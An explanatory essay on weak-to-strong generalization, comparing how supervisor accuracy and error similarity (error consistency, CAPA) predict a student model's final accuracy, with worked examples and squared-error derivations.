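# Trading supervisor accuracy against dissimilarity when choosing AI supervisors

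## How a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and what there is to choose

Much of machine learning relies on labelled examples, such as a question with its right answer, a review marked positive or negative, or two chatbot replies with a note of which one is better. People usually write the labels. When people are too slow or too expensive, or don't know the subject well enough, developers can train one AI model, the student, on labels written by another, the supervisor.

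A large student model often ends up more accurate than the small supervisor that labelled its training data, even though some of the labels were wrong. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

A developer may have several possible supervisors, which can differ in how often they are wrong and which questions they get wrong. An accurate supervisor may make much the same mistakes as the student, while a less accurate one makes different mistakes. It is not obvious which will produce the better student.

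### The procedure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. It goes like this:

1. Take a small pretrained language model, meaning one that has learned from a large body of text but has had no training on the task at hand. Fine-tune it (train it a little further) on examples of the task with true labels. This model is the supervisor.
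2. Run the supervisor on fresh examples and keep its predictions as labels. Some of them will be wrong.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the fresh examples with the supervisor's labels. The student sees no true labels.
4. Test the student on a further set of examples, this time against true labels.

For comparison, the experimenters fine-tune the large model on true labels to see how well it could have done with a perfect supervisor.

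For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept related questions, such as two about the same passage, in the same half so that the supervisor would not label questions closely related to those it had trained on. The labels were probabilities, such as "80% yes". Two years later, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used the same three kinds of model: a weak supervisor, a student, and a large model trained on true labels.

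The experimenters hold back the true labels and train the student on worse ones to imitate a situation in which nobody has true labels. Developers now steer AI systems largely through human ratings. People judge a model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. But if a system more capable than its reviewers wrote a million lines of complicated code, the reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run or whether it did what the user wanted. They would be weak supervisors of a strong student. Nobody can yet run a full experiment with people supervising such a system, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the more capable system.

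They were hopeful because the student might already know most of what it needs. A model that can write complicated code can probably also tell, in some sense, whether the code follows the instructions. The supervisor's labels then only have to indicate which task is wanted. Training that brings out what the student already knew, rather than teaching it something new, is called elicitation. How much of the improvement is elicitation matters a good deal when choosing a supervisor. If all of it is, knowing things the student doesn't gives a supervisor no advantage.

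The inventors of the analogy with human supervisors named two weaknesses in it. First, future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more easily than today's large models copy the errors of small ones. Second, the large models were trained on a great deal of human-written text, some of it relevant to the test tasks, which may have made their knowledge unusually easy to bring out. Both weaknesses would make the experiments look too optimistic. The first also matters for choosing a supervisor, because that choice depends on which errors the student copies.

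### The first results

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 standard language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles where the model had to find the best move, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a person had preferred.

The student beat its supervisor in almost every combination, but the margin varied a lot. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 (a much smaller system from 2019) typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that supervisor and GPT-4 trained on true labels. On chess, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was close to them in size. On the ChatGPT preferences, students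 recovered roughly 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

For a given supervisor, larger students recovered more of the distance on the language tasks but less of it on chess.

Some changes to the training helped, but none worked in every setting. One was an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues left open why results were so much better on the language tasks than on the preference task. They ran some first tests with artificial errors, but otherwise left open how different kinds of supervisor error affect the student.

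### Scoring a student

The fraction of the distance recovered is one of several ways to score the result, and different scores can rank different supervisors first. An invented example illustrates the scores. A student answers 75% of test questions correctly before it trains on any of its supervisor's labels, and the supervisor answers 79% correctly. The student reaches 82% after training on those labels, and would have reached 86% with true labels.

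- **Final accuracy** is the student's accuracy on true labels after training on the supervisor's labels: 82%.
- **Gain over the start** is final accuracy minus the accuracy the student began with: 82 − 75 = 7 points.
- **Gain over the supervisor** is final accuracy minus the supervisor's accuracy: 82 − 79 = 3 points. In work that measures squared error instead of accuracy, it is the supervisor's error minus the student's.
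- **The ceiling** is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on true labels: 86%.
- **Performance gap recovered (PGR)** is the gain over the supervisor divided by the distance from supervisor to ceiling: (82 − 79) / (86 − 79) = 3/7, or about 0.43.

A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on true labels.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) averaged 180 training runs across 12 supervisor-student pairs and 15 language tasks. The students started at 75.1%. The supervisors scored 4.1 points above that, the trained students 7.4 points above it, and the ceiling was 11.2 points above it.

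"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word, because a supervisor may get questions right that the student would miss even after training on true labels. Goel and colleagues therefore gave a second estimate, which adds what the supervisor knows to what true labels bring out of the student. It was 14.1 points above the start, and no student in their experiments got near it on average. The definition does allow a student to pass the ordinary ceiling, which would give it a PGR above 1.

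Now give the same student another supervisor, one that is right only 70% of the time, and suppose that the student reaches 80%.

| | 79% supervisor | 70% supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 75% | 75% |
| Final accuracy | **82%** | 80% |
| Gain over the start | **7 points** | 5 points |
| Gain over the supervisor | 3 points | **10 points** |
| Ceiling | 86% | 86% |
| PGR | 0.43 | **0.63** |

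The 70% supervisor scores much higher than the 79% supervisor on both gain over the supervisor and PGR, but it produces a less accurate student. PGR equals 1 − (ceiling − final accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor accuracy), so a worse supervisor raises PGR by making the denominator larger, even if the student doesn't improve. With the 70% supervisor, any final accuracy between about 77% and 82% would give a higher PGR than the 79% supervisor's, but a less accurate student.

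Training can even harm a student that beats its supervisor. If the student of the 70% supervisor had finished at 74%, it would have beaten its supervisor by 4 points, with a PGR of 0.25, but been less accurate than without the training. Burns and colleagues found something similar on chess puzzles, where some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models with no puzzle training.

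None of this makes PGR a bad measure for the job it usually does, which is to compare training methods while the supervisor and the student stay the same. There it always ranks the methods in the same order as final accuracy. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used it in this way, with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of nine AI agents, running Anthropic's Claude, then got to 0.97 within five days. The supervisor was the same throughout, so the method of training alone can make an enormous difference, and a fair comparison between two supervisors has to hold it fixed. (The methods may not travel well: another of the agents' better ones, tried on a production-scale Claude model, brought half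 a point, which was within the noise.)

PGR and gain over the supervisor are the wrong targets when choosing a supervisor. Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that when developers mix labels from several supervisors, the weights that maximize the gain over the supervisor can leave the student arbitrarily worse off than the weights that minimize the student's own error. They also showed that a student may beat its own supervisor without beating the best one available, and that even a student that beats the best supervisor may do worse than one trained on true labels. Unlike the arithmetic in the table, their proofs assume squared error and a linear learner, one whose predictions are a linear function of its training labels. Their experiments also use synthetic data, so the results may not hold for fine-tuned language models.

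That leaves the student's final accuracy as the measure for comparing supervisors. If they all teach the same student, the student's gain in accuracy would rank them in the same order, because the same starting accuracy is subtracted each time.

Final accuracy can also be compared with what the student would reach without a supervisor, since the true labels used to train the supervisor could have been used to train the student directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) measures this with the outperforming ratio. This is the error of a strong model trained on the few true labels divided by the error of the student trained on the supervisor's labels, counting only error above the unavoidable minimum. A ratio below 1 means that direct training worked better. In the invented case, if direct training on the few true labels had brought the student to 83%, neither supervisor would have been worth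 using, whatever its PGR.

Measuring final accuracy requires true labels and a training run for every candidate supervisor. A developer who must choose beforehand has to predict it from something else.

### The choice

Suppose there are two candidate supervisors. Supervisor A is more accurate and makes most of its mistakes on questions the student also gets wrong, while Supervisor B is less accurate and makes its mistakes on other questions. In this invented example, the untrained student gets 75 of 100 questions right.

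| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of 100 | 80 | 74 |
| Right where the student is wrong (25 questions) | 9 | 17 |
| Wrong where the student is right (75 questions) | 4 | 18 |
| Wrong where the student is wrong | 16 | 8 |

The case for A is that fewer of its labels are wrong. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would end at 80% with A and at 74% with B, which is worse than where it started. Most of A's errors also fall on questions the student would have missed anyway, so only 4 in 100 of its labels can turn a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 18 in 100 of B's. If supervision only elicits what the student already knows, B's extra knowledge is wasted and A's more accurate labels should produce the better student. The language results of Burns and colleagues partly support this, since larger supervisors gave higher PGR. But those supervisors all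 came from one family of models and differed mainly in size, so the comparison does not test what happens when a weaker supervisor also makes errors on different questions.

The argument for B is that it can correct more of the student's mistakes. A is also wrong on 16 of the student's 25 mistakes, and because the questions are yes-or-no, its labels there confirm the student's wrong answers. B gives the right answer on 17 of the 25. A student that accepted every correction and resisted every new error would reach 84% accuracy with A and 92% with B. The higher ceiling that Goel and colleagues estimated rests on the same idea. They also found larger gains on tasks where the supervisor's and student's errors were less similar, beyond what the two models' accuracies would predict.

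Real students copy some of the wrong labels and resist others. They can also learn to answer questions that both they and the supervisor got wrong at first. Whether B's 17 corrections outweigh its 18 new errors depends on how many of each the student learns.

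## Measured similarity and the student gains that go with it

Supervisor A shares most of its mistakes with the student, and Supervisor B shares few. To compare real candidates this way, a developer has to measure how much two models' mistakes overlap.

The simplest measure of similarity is raw agreement, the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. It makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and make mistakes independently. Both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two models that also make mistakes independently but are each right only half the time agree on 50%.

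### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this by subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They were comparing people with image-recognition networks and wanted to know whether both found the same pictures hard. Their measure, error consistency, is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the raw agreement, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). The formula divides the agreement beyond chance by its maximum possible value. A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models would, a negative value means that they agree less often, and a value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions.

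Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three experiments.

For the invented supervisors A and B, with a student that gets 75 of 100 questions right, the sums come out like this:

| | Supervisor A (80% right) | Supervisor B (74% right) |
|---|---|---|
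| Both right | 71 | 57 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Expected agreement | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Error consistency | 0.63 | 0.08 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to interpret such values. If two models are equally accurate, and one copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the questions and answers the rest independently, their error consistency equals that fraction. B is almost exactly as accurate as the student, so its 0.08 is what copying on 8% of the questions would produce.

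The values are harder to interpret when the accuracies differ, because a gap in accuracy limits how high error consistency can go. If a supervisor is right 90% of the time and the student 60%, they must disagree on at least 30% of the questions, and error consistency cannot exceed 0.29. Even if the student missed every question the supervisor missed, the two would still look rather different.

This matters when the candidates differ in accuracy, because two supervisors can be equally similar to the student but differ in usefulness. Suppose again that the student is at 75%, and that a supervisor at 90% makes only mistakes the student also makes, which gives an error consistency of 0.5. The supervisor corrects 15 of the student's answers in 100 and introduces no new errors. A supervisor at 75% can also have an error consistency of 0.5, but it corrects about 9 answers in 100 and introduces about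 9 new errors.

The two accuracies and error consistency together do determine both counts. The models differ in being right or wrong on a share D = (1 − k)(1 − c_exp) of the questions, and then

corrections = (D + supervisor's accuracy − student's accuracy) / 2

new errors = (D − supervisor's accuracy + student's accuracy) / 2

For B, D is 0.35, which gives the 17 corrections and 18 new errors of the original example. The formulas also imply that, of two equally accurate supervisors, the one less similar to the student offers more corrections, with one extra new error for each extra correction. Again, whether this helps depends on how many of each the student learns, which error consistency does not measure.

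The measurements are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for error consistency was about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. They recommend using at least 1,000 questions and models with about 75% accuracy, and no more than 90%, since a very accurate model makes too few errors to compare. When they added intervals to a published ranking of vision models by their consistency with people, every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. A developer who ranks several similar supervisors on a few hundred questions can expect overlapping intervals too.

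### CAPA

Language models often answer questions with more than two options, so two models can choose different wrong answers, which error consistency counts as agreement. It also uses only each model's final answer, so two models count as disagreeing if one gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51% and the other gives them 51% and 49%, even though their predictions are nearly identical.

Goel and colleagues designed a measure without these two defects, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It keeps the formula of error consistency and changes what goes into it:

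- c_obs is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. For one question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. Then average over all questions.
- c_exp = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × the average of 1/(n − 1), where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option and n is the number of options in a question.

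The factor 1/(n − 1) is the chance that two unrelated models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong, assuming each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. If a plausible wrong option leads both models to agree more often than that, CAPA counts the extra agreement as similarity.

Goel and colleagues also give an example of the calculation, using two questions with two options each. On the first question, the two models give the right option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. On the second, they give the wrong option probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The chance of agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on the first question and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 on the second, so c_obs is their average, 0.61. Each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.55, so c_exp is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is then (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.21. Error consistency is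 1, because both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second.

The example also shows that CAPA falls when models are less confident. Two copies of the same model that are right on 75% of two-option questions have a CAPA of 0.76 if they always assign 95% probability to their chosen answer. If they assign only 60%, their CAPA is 0.03, although they still give identical answers. A low CAPA may therefore reflect low confidence rather than different mistakes.

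On two-option tasks, where there is only one way to be wrong, CAPA becomes error consistency if each model puts all its probability on one answer. Goel and colleagues found that using the probabilities added little on these tasks. CAPA had the highest correlation with the students' gains, but error consistency showed the same trend. A third measure, based on the distance between the models' probabilities without any correction for accuracy, gave noisier results. Error consistency is therefore probably good enough for a yes-or-no task. Both measures need trusted labels (a small set of examples with labels known to be right) because c_exp depends on accuracy.

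### Similarity and gain in twelve pairs of models

In February 2025, Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether students gain more from supervisors that are less like them. The four supervisors had roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters (Google's gemma-2-2b, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Microsoft's phi-2), and the three students had 7 to 9 billion (gemma-2-9b, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). Every supervisor taught every student on 15 language tasks, all converted to two-option questions. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a review is positive, and which answer to a science question is right.

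Each task had 10,000 training examples, half for the supervisor and half for the student, plus 1,000 for measuring similarity and 5,000 for testing the result. The supervisor's answers were compared with the student's answers before training, which were obtained by training only a small classifier on top of the student.

The students learned with the confidence-weighted loss that Burns and colleagues had introduced:

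loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the supervisor's label + α × mismatch with the student's own answer, rounded to a firm yes or no

The weight α grows early in training. The second term rewards confidence, so these students probably copied less from their supervisors, whether the supervisors were right or wrong, than they would have under plain imitation.

Students improved more over their starting performance when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. On its face this is a very strong relationship, since similarity would account for about 72% of the variation in gain.

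Differences in accuracy could produce much of the −0.85 correlation, though. A supervisor that is far more accurate than the student can improve the student more, and the accuracy gap also lowers their measured similarity. When Goel and colleagues controlled for this gap, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which was still statistically significant (p < 0.01). Similarity then accounts for about 12% of the variation in student gains that the gap leaves unexplained. It seems to help predict the gains beyond what accuracy does, but much less than you would infer from the original correlation.

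### Which of the supervisor's answers the students learned

The correlation can't show whether students gained new knowledge from their supervisors or only learned to use what they already had. A supervisor may differ from the untrained student simply because the student has not yet learned what the task requires. Goel and colleagues therefore also compared the supervisor with the ceiling model, which is the same large model as the student but trained on true labels. They trained the ceiling model on the same half of the data as the supervisor, so neither was trained on the examples used to train the student.

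They then sorted the test questions into four groups by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right, and counted how often the trained student was right in each group. The approximate shares in the table below are derived from the average accuracies in their experiments.

| | Share of questions | Trained student right |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and ceiling model both right | 76% | 97.2% |
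| Only the ceiling model right | 10% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor right | 3% | 42.2% |
| Both wrong | 11% | 12.2% |

On questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student answered correctly 71.9% of the time, despite the supervisor's influence. Goel and colleagues attribute this to elicitation, because the supervisor could not have taught the student those answers. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student answered correctly 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues took this as evidence that the supervisor passes on complementary knowledge, meaning things it gets right for learnable reasons and the student would otherwise get wrong.

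Students were also right on about 12% of the questions that both other models got wrong, mostly by luck. Goel and colleagues found that training a model on the other half of the true labels changes 10 or 11% of its answers, and because each question has only two options, changing a wrong answer makes it right.

But the same luck makes the 42.2% harder to interpret. Suppose that about 10% of the ceiling model's answers change when it trains on the other half of the data, and that its accuracy stays the same. Half of the changes, or about 5 questions in 100, must then turn wrong answers into right ones. The ceiling model gets only about 14 in 100 wrong, so a second ceiling model would correct more than a third of the first one's mistakes without any help from a supervisor. It might correct an even larger share on questions easy enough for a small supervisor to answer. So some of the 42.2% probably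 doesn't come from the supervisor's knowledge. To find out how much, one could train a second large model on true labels and score it on the same questions.

The supervisor's labels clearly affect the students' answers. When the supervisor and the ceiling model were both wrong, the students got well under a third of the questions right. On the training questions, the students were right 59% of the time when only the supervisor was right, and 56% of the time when only the ceiling model was. On new questions, their answers moved back towards what the large model would have answered anyway.

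The shares in the table limit how much the students could have gained from complementary knowledge. The supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong on only about 3 questions in 100. The students already got 42% of those right, so perfect transfer would have added less than two percentage points, while perfect elicitation would have added almost three.

The split also allows a rough estimate of whether the extra corrections from a less similar supervisor outweigh the extra errors. If two equally accurate supervisors differ on two questions, one that the ceiling model gets right and one that it gets wrong, the similar supervisor gets only the first right and the different supervisor gets only the second right. At the average rates in the table, the similar supervisor's student gets 0.972 + 0.122 = 1.09 of the two questions right, and the different supervisor's student gets 0.719 + 0.422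 = 1.14. Switching to the different supervisor on ten such pairs per 100 questions would improve the student's accuracy by about half a point. This assumes that the average rates hold for any question, which they may not, since questions that small models get right tend to be easier. I would not rely on the exact figure, but it suggests that the benefit at equal accuracy is small and that a modest loss of accuracy could cancel it.

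### The case of phi-2

Goel and colleagues also reported the split for each pair of models, so we can compare four supervisors teaching the same student. In each cell below, the first number is the student's percentage accuracy where only the supervisor was right, and the second is its percentage accuracy where only the ceiling model was right.

| Supervisor | Teaching gemma-2-9b | Teaching Qwen2.5-7B | Teaching Llama-3.1-8B |
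|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | 45.2 / 71.0 | 34.9 / 75.0 | 40.1 / 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.1 / 69.4 | 36.9 / 73.3 | 39.6 / 72.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 / 71.0 | 36.2 / 77.2 | 41.7 / 73.4 |
| phi-2 | **50.2** / 67.9 | **44.2** / 71.1 | **44.2** / 69.0 |

With all three students, phi-2 passed on the most complementary knowledge and elicited the least. It is also the only supervisor without a larger model from the same family among the students.

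Phi-2's training was also unusual. According to Microsoft Research's *Phi-2*, the post announcing the model, its developers trained it on synthetic "textbook-quality" texts, written to teach common sense and general knowledge, and on web pages filtered for educational value. They also built in knowledge from an earlier model in the series. The different training data may have given phi-2 different knowledge, and the students may have benefited from it.

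That may be right, but the table shows more directly that phi-2's students sided with their supervisor more often than other students did. On a two-option question, a student has sided with its supervisor if it is right where only the supervisor is right, or wrong where only the supervisor is wrong. Compared with the average for the other three supervisors, phi-2's students followed it about 5 points more often when it alone was right and about 3 points more often when it alone was wrong. Questions of the second kind are roughly three times as common. If phi-2 had an average number of each kind, its extra influence slightly lowered its students' accuracy. But its numbers may well have differed from the average, which could reverse the result.

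The pattern reverses on the training questions. There, phi-2's students had the right answer 57.6% of the time when only phi-2 did, and the equivalent figure for the other supervisors was 59.4%. Phi-2's students seem to have memorized slightly fewer of its labels but learned more of how it answers new questions. This could be because phi-2's answers follow rules that a student can learn, or because phi-2 is better at the tasks. Its developers wrote much of its training text to teach common sense, which at least three of the 15 tasks test. These explanations are hard to tell apart with one unusual supervisor and differences of a few points.

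Whether the supervisor and student came from the same model family made no consistent difference. Gemma-2-2b passed on less complementary knowledge to the larger Gemma model than any other supervisor did, but the Qwen and Llama supervisors each ranked second of four with the larger model from their own family.

### From tasks to supervisors

The correlation of −0.85 comes mostly from comparing different tasks, whereas a developer choosing a supervisor is comparing several candidates for one task. Goel and colleagues observed that similarity depended mainly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task. They found that students gain more on tasks where supervisor and student differ more, which doesn't imply that the more different supervisor produces the better student on a given task.

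The same observation makes the statistical evidence weaker than it looks. The 180 training runs covered only 15 tasks, and if the twelve runs on a task have nearly the same similarity, they are not independent pieces of evidence. In the extreme case, where each task counts as one observation, a correlation of −0.85 would still be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the correlation after controlling for the accuracy gap is −0.35, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in five.

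A task can also show low similarity and large gains without any complementary knowledge. On some tasks the untrained student may barely understand the question, so its answers are close to guesses, which have an error consistency near zero with any supervisor. Its accuracy can also rise a lot once reasonable labels make the task clear. Controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student does not remove this effect. A student at 60% with a supervisor at 65% has the same gap as a student at 90% with a supervisor at 95%, but much more room to improve. The analysis would be more convincing if it also controlled for the student's starting accuracy.

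The choice of supervisors also matters. Goel and colleagues initially included three more, SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. On some tasks these were less accurate than the untrained student, and training on their labels made the student worse. All three were dropped from the analysis. (The paper's list of models still names the 1-billion Llama, but the results are for the 3-billion one.) This was reasonable for studying how students improve, but it removed the evidence most needed by a developer choosing between A and B, because B is less accurate than the student it would teach, as the dropped supervisors were on some tasks. If the dropped supervisors' mistakes also differed from the student's, including them would have weakened the correlation, because low similarity would have gone with a decline in the student's accuracy.

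Goel and colleagues do not claim that low similarity causes the gains. They wrote that showing this would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which they called an open problem. To settle the question for a given task, researchers would need to choose several supervisors that are equally accurate but differ in their similarity to one student, train the student in the same way on each supervisor's labels, and compare final accuracy. They would have to exclude random errors, which also lower measured similarity.

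Nobody seems to have published that experiment or a direct replication of the original one, and related work from 2025 and 2026 has mixed results. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) supports the link in theory. For tasks where a misleading cue tends to accompany the right answer in the training data, it derives a gain that grows as the supervisor and student become less similar. However, similarity there means overlap between the models' internal features, and the gain is the student's improvement over its supervisor, which is the wrong quantity to maximize when choosing a supervisor.

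*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found a slight difference in the other direction. It trained chat models on preference data, with a 3B Llama model supervising a 7B Qwen model, and a 3B Qwen model supervising an 8B Llama model. These students scored roughly 1.0 to 1.5 points lower on average than students with a supervisor from their own family. If models from different families make less similar mistakes, then the less similar supervisors did slightly worse here. But the comparison doesn't measure similarity, and changing the family also changes the supervisor's capability, so this is weak evidence against choosing a dissimilar supervisor.

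Li and Cai cite the results of Goel and colleagues as a sign that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a supervisor. They also prove, for linear learners and squared error, that even the size of every supervisor's errors and the exact overlap between different supervisors' errors do not determine how well the student does. Its performance also depends on which of those errors it can represent.

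## Which of a supervisor's errors the student inherits

A student can only learn patterns it can represent. It learns a supervisor's mistakes if they follow such a pattern, and otherwise training averages them out. An inaccurate supervisor can therefore still be a good one if the student learns few of its errors.

### An apprentice valuing houses

Suppose an apprentice learns to value houses by studying an estate agent's valuations, and considers only whether each house is small or large. Half the houses are small and worth £200,000, and half are large and worth £300,000. The agent makes two mistakes. She values every large house £10,000 too high, and her mood leads her to add £20,000 to every valuation on sunny days and subtract £20,000 on rainy days. For both sizes of house, she makes half her valuations on sunny days and half on rainy days.

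| | Agent, sunny day | Agent, rainy day | Apprentice learns | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small house | 220 | 180 | 200 | 200 |
| Large house | 330 | 290 | 310 | 300 |

The apprentice knows nothing about the weather, so he can at best match the agent's average valuation for each size. He copies the extra 10 on large houses, but the effect of the weather cancels out in the average. The agent's mean squared error is 450 and the apprentice's is 50. The inherited error, here 50, is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent and copies. The other 400 is the filtered error, which the student cannot represent and so does not copy.

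Whether a student inherits an error depends on the student as well as the supervisor. An apprentice who also noted the weather would learn to add 20 on sunny days, and would be exactly as wrong as the agent. A more capable student is not necessarily better at filtering out errors, because it can represent more of the supervisor's mistakes as well as more of the truth.

The apprentice would make some errors even with perfect labels. Suppose a garden makes a house worth 5 more than the values above, the lack of one makes it worth 5 less, and half the houses of each size have gardens. The agent allows for this correctly, but that doesn't help the apprentice, who doesn't look at gardens. His floor is therefore a squared error of 25, whoever teaches him.

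A supervisor can also be wrong by leaving something out. If the apprentice did look at gardens but the agent ignored them, the agent's valuations would be the same with and without a garden, and he would learn that gardens are worth nothing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, proved a general version of this for linear models. When the supervisor cannot represent some part of the truth and the student can, the student trained on its labels loses that part, and no amount of extra labelled data brings it back. Small supervisors probably have many such gaps, and a stronger student can inherit more of them.

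### The formula for squared error

The same split works for any student that predicts with a weighted sum of fixed features, as long as training finds the weights that minimize the mean squared error between the student's predictions and the labels. Such a student could be a large pretrained network whose internal features stay frozen while training adjusts only the last layer.

The supervisor's labels are g = f + e, where f is the true answers and e is the supervisor's errors. For any function h, ‖h‖² is the average of h² over all questions, so ‖e‖² is the supervisor's mean squared error. The functions the student can represent form a flat space, like a plane inside a room, and training takes the student to the point in that space nearest to the labels. This is an orthogonal projection, which splits any function h into a part Ph that lies in the space and a remainder Qh at right angles to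 it, meaning that the product of Qh and any function the student can represent averages to zero over the questions.

The student's error then follows in three steps:

1. Projecting a sum gives the sum of the projections, so the trained student predicts Pg = Pf + Pe.
2. The truth is f = Pf + Qf, so the student misses it by Pg − f = Pe − Qf.
3. Pe lies in the plane and Qf is at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squares add: ‖Pg − f‖² = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖².

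Here ‖Qf‖² is the floor, the error of a student trained on true labels, and ‖Pe‖² is the inherited error. The supervisor's own error splits in the same way, into ‖Pe‖² and the filtered error ‖Qe‖². This gives

student's error = floor + inherited error

supervisor's error = inherited error + filtered error

gain over the supervisor = filtered error − floor

With gardens included, the apprentice's error is 25 + 50 = 75, the agent's is still 50 + 400 = 450, and the gain is 400 − 25 = 375.

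Li and Cai extended the formula from one supervisor to weighted mixtures of several by replacing e with the errors of the mixed labels. They also showed that no supervisor can bring this kind of student's error below the floor it would reach with true labels. The higher ceiling that Goel and colleagues estimated for language models therefore does not exist for a linear student of this kind.

### Three supervisors

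Supervisor accuracy counts inherited and filtered error equally, but only inherited error harms the student. Ranking supervisors by accuracy can therefore put them in the wrong order. Suppose three supervisors teach the same student, which could represent the truth perfectly and so has an error floor of zero. The numbers are squared errors, so lower is better in the first four rows.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B | Supervisor C |
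|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | 1.5 | **0.5** | 1 |
| Filtered error | 0.5 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Supervisor's error | **2** | 4 | 10 |
| Student's error | 1.5 | **0.5** | 1 |
| Gain over the supervisor | 0.5 | 3.5 | **9** |
| PGR | 0.25 | 0.88 | **0.90** |

Supervisor B has twice the error of supervisor A, but B's student has a third of the error of A's student. Supervisor C has five times A's error, and its student is still better than A's, though it has twice the error of B's. B therefore produces the best of the three students, but a developer who chose by supervisor accuracy would pick A. One who chose by gain over the supervisor or by PGR would pick C, which has the highest value of both.

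A higher floor would not change the order of the students. If the floor were 1, their errors would be 2.5, 1.5 and 2. But A's student would then be worse than A, because it would filter out only 0.5 of A's error and add 1 from what it cannot represent.

Error consistency and CAPA depend on the student's mistakes before training, but the formula does not include those mistakes. A supervisor can score low on both measures and still make mistakes that the student easily learns. For example, an apprentice who already values every house correctly by size shares none of the agent's mistakes, but training on her valuations would still teach him to overprice large houses.

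The comparison is not quite fair, because the linear student in the formula starts with all its weights at zero, so it has features but no earlier answers. A language model already has answers before training, and some of them may survive it. Li and Cai note that a student starting from nonzero weights needs an extra term, which their formula leaves out.

### The misfit identity

Measuring the inherited error requires true answers, but misfit, the trained student's remaining disagreement with its supervisor's labels, can be measured without them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a link between misfit and the student's gain over the supervisor.

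If a linear student can represent the truth, its gain over the supervisor equals its misfit, which measures how far it is from fitting the supervisor's labels. The misfit is ‖g − Pg‖² = ‖Qg‖² = ‖Qf + Qe‖². Qf is zero in this case, so the misfit is ‖Qe‖², the filtered error. The floor is also zero, so the filtered error is the whole gain.

Charikar and colleagues proved a more general version, in which the functions available to the student need only form a convex set. This means that mixing two of them in any proportion gives another function in the set. The argument is geometric:

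1. The trained student is the point of the set nearest to the supervisor's labels.
2. The truth is also in the set, so by convexity the whole straight line from the student to the truth is too.
3. A small step along that line cannot bring the student closer to the labels, or it would not have been the nearest point.
4. The directions from the student to the truth and to the labels must therefore be at least 90 degrees apart.
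5. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. The supervisor's error is therefore at least the student's error plus the misfit.

The gain is then at least the misfit and can be larger. This result holds for any supervisor, provided that the loss is squared, the student is chosen from a convex set that contains the truth, and training exactly minimizes the loss over all possible questions. If the student can only approximate the truth or trains on a limited sample, the inequality has extra error terms, which shrink as the student's representation improves and the sample grows.

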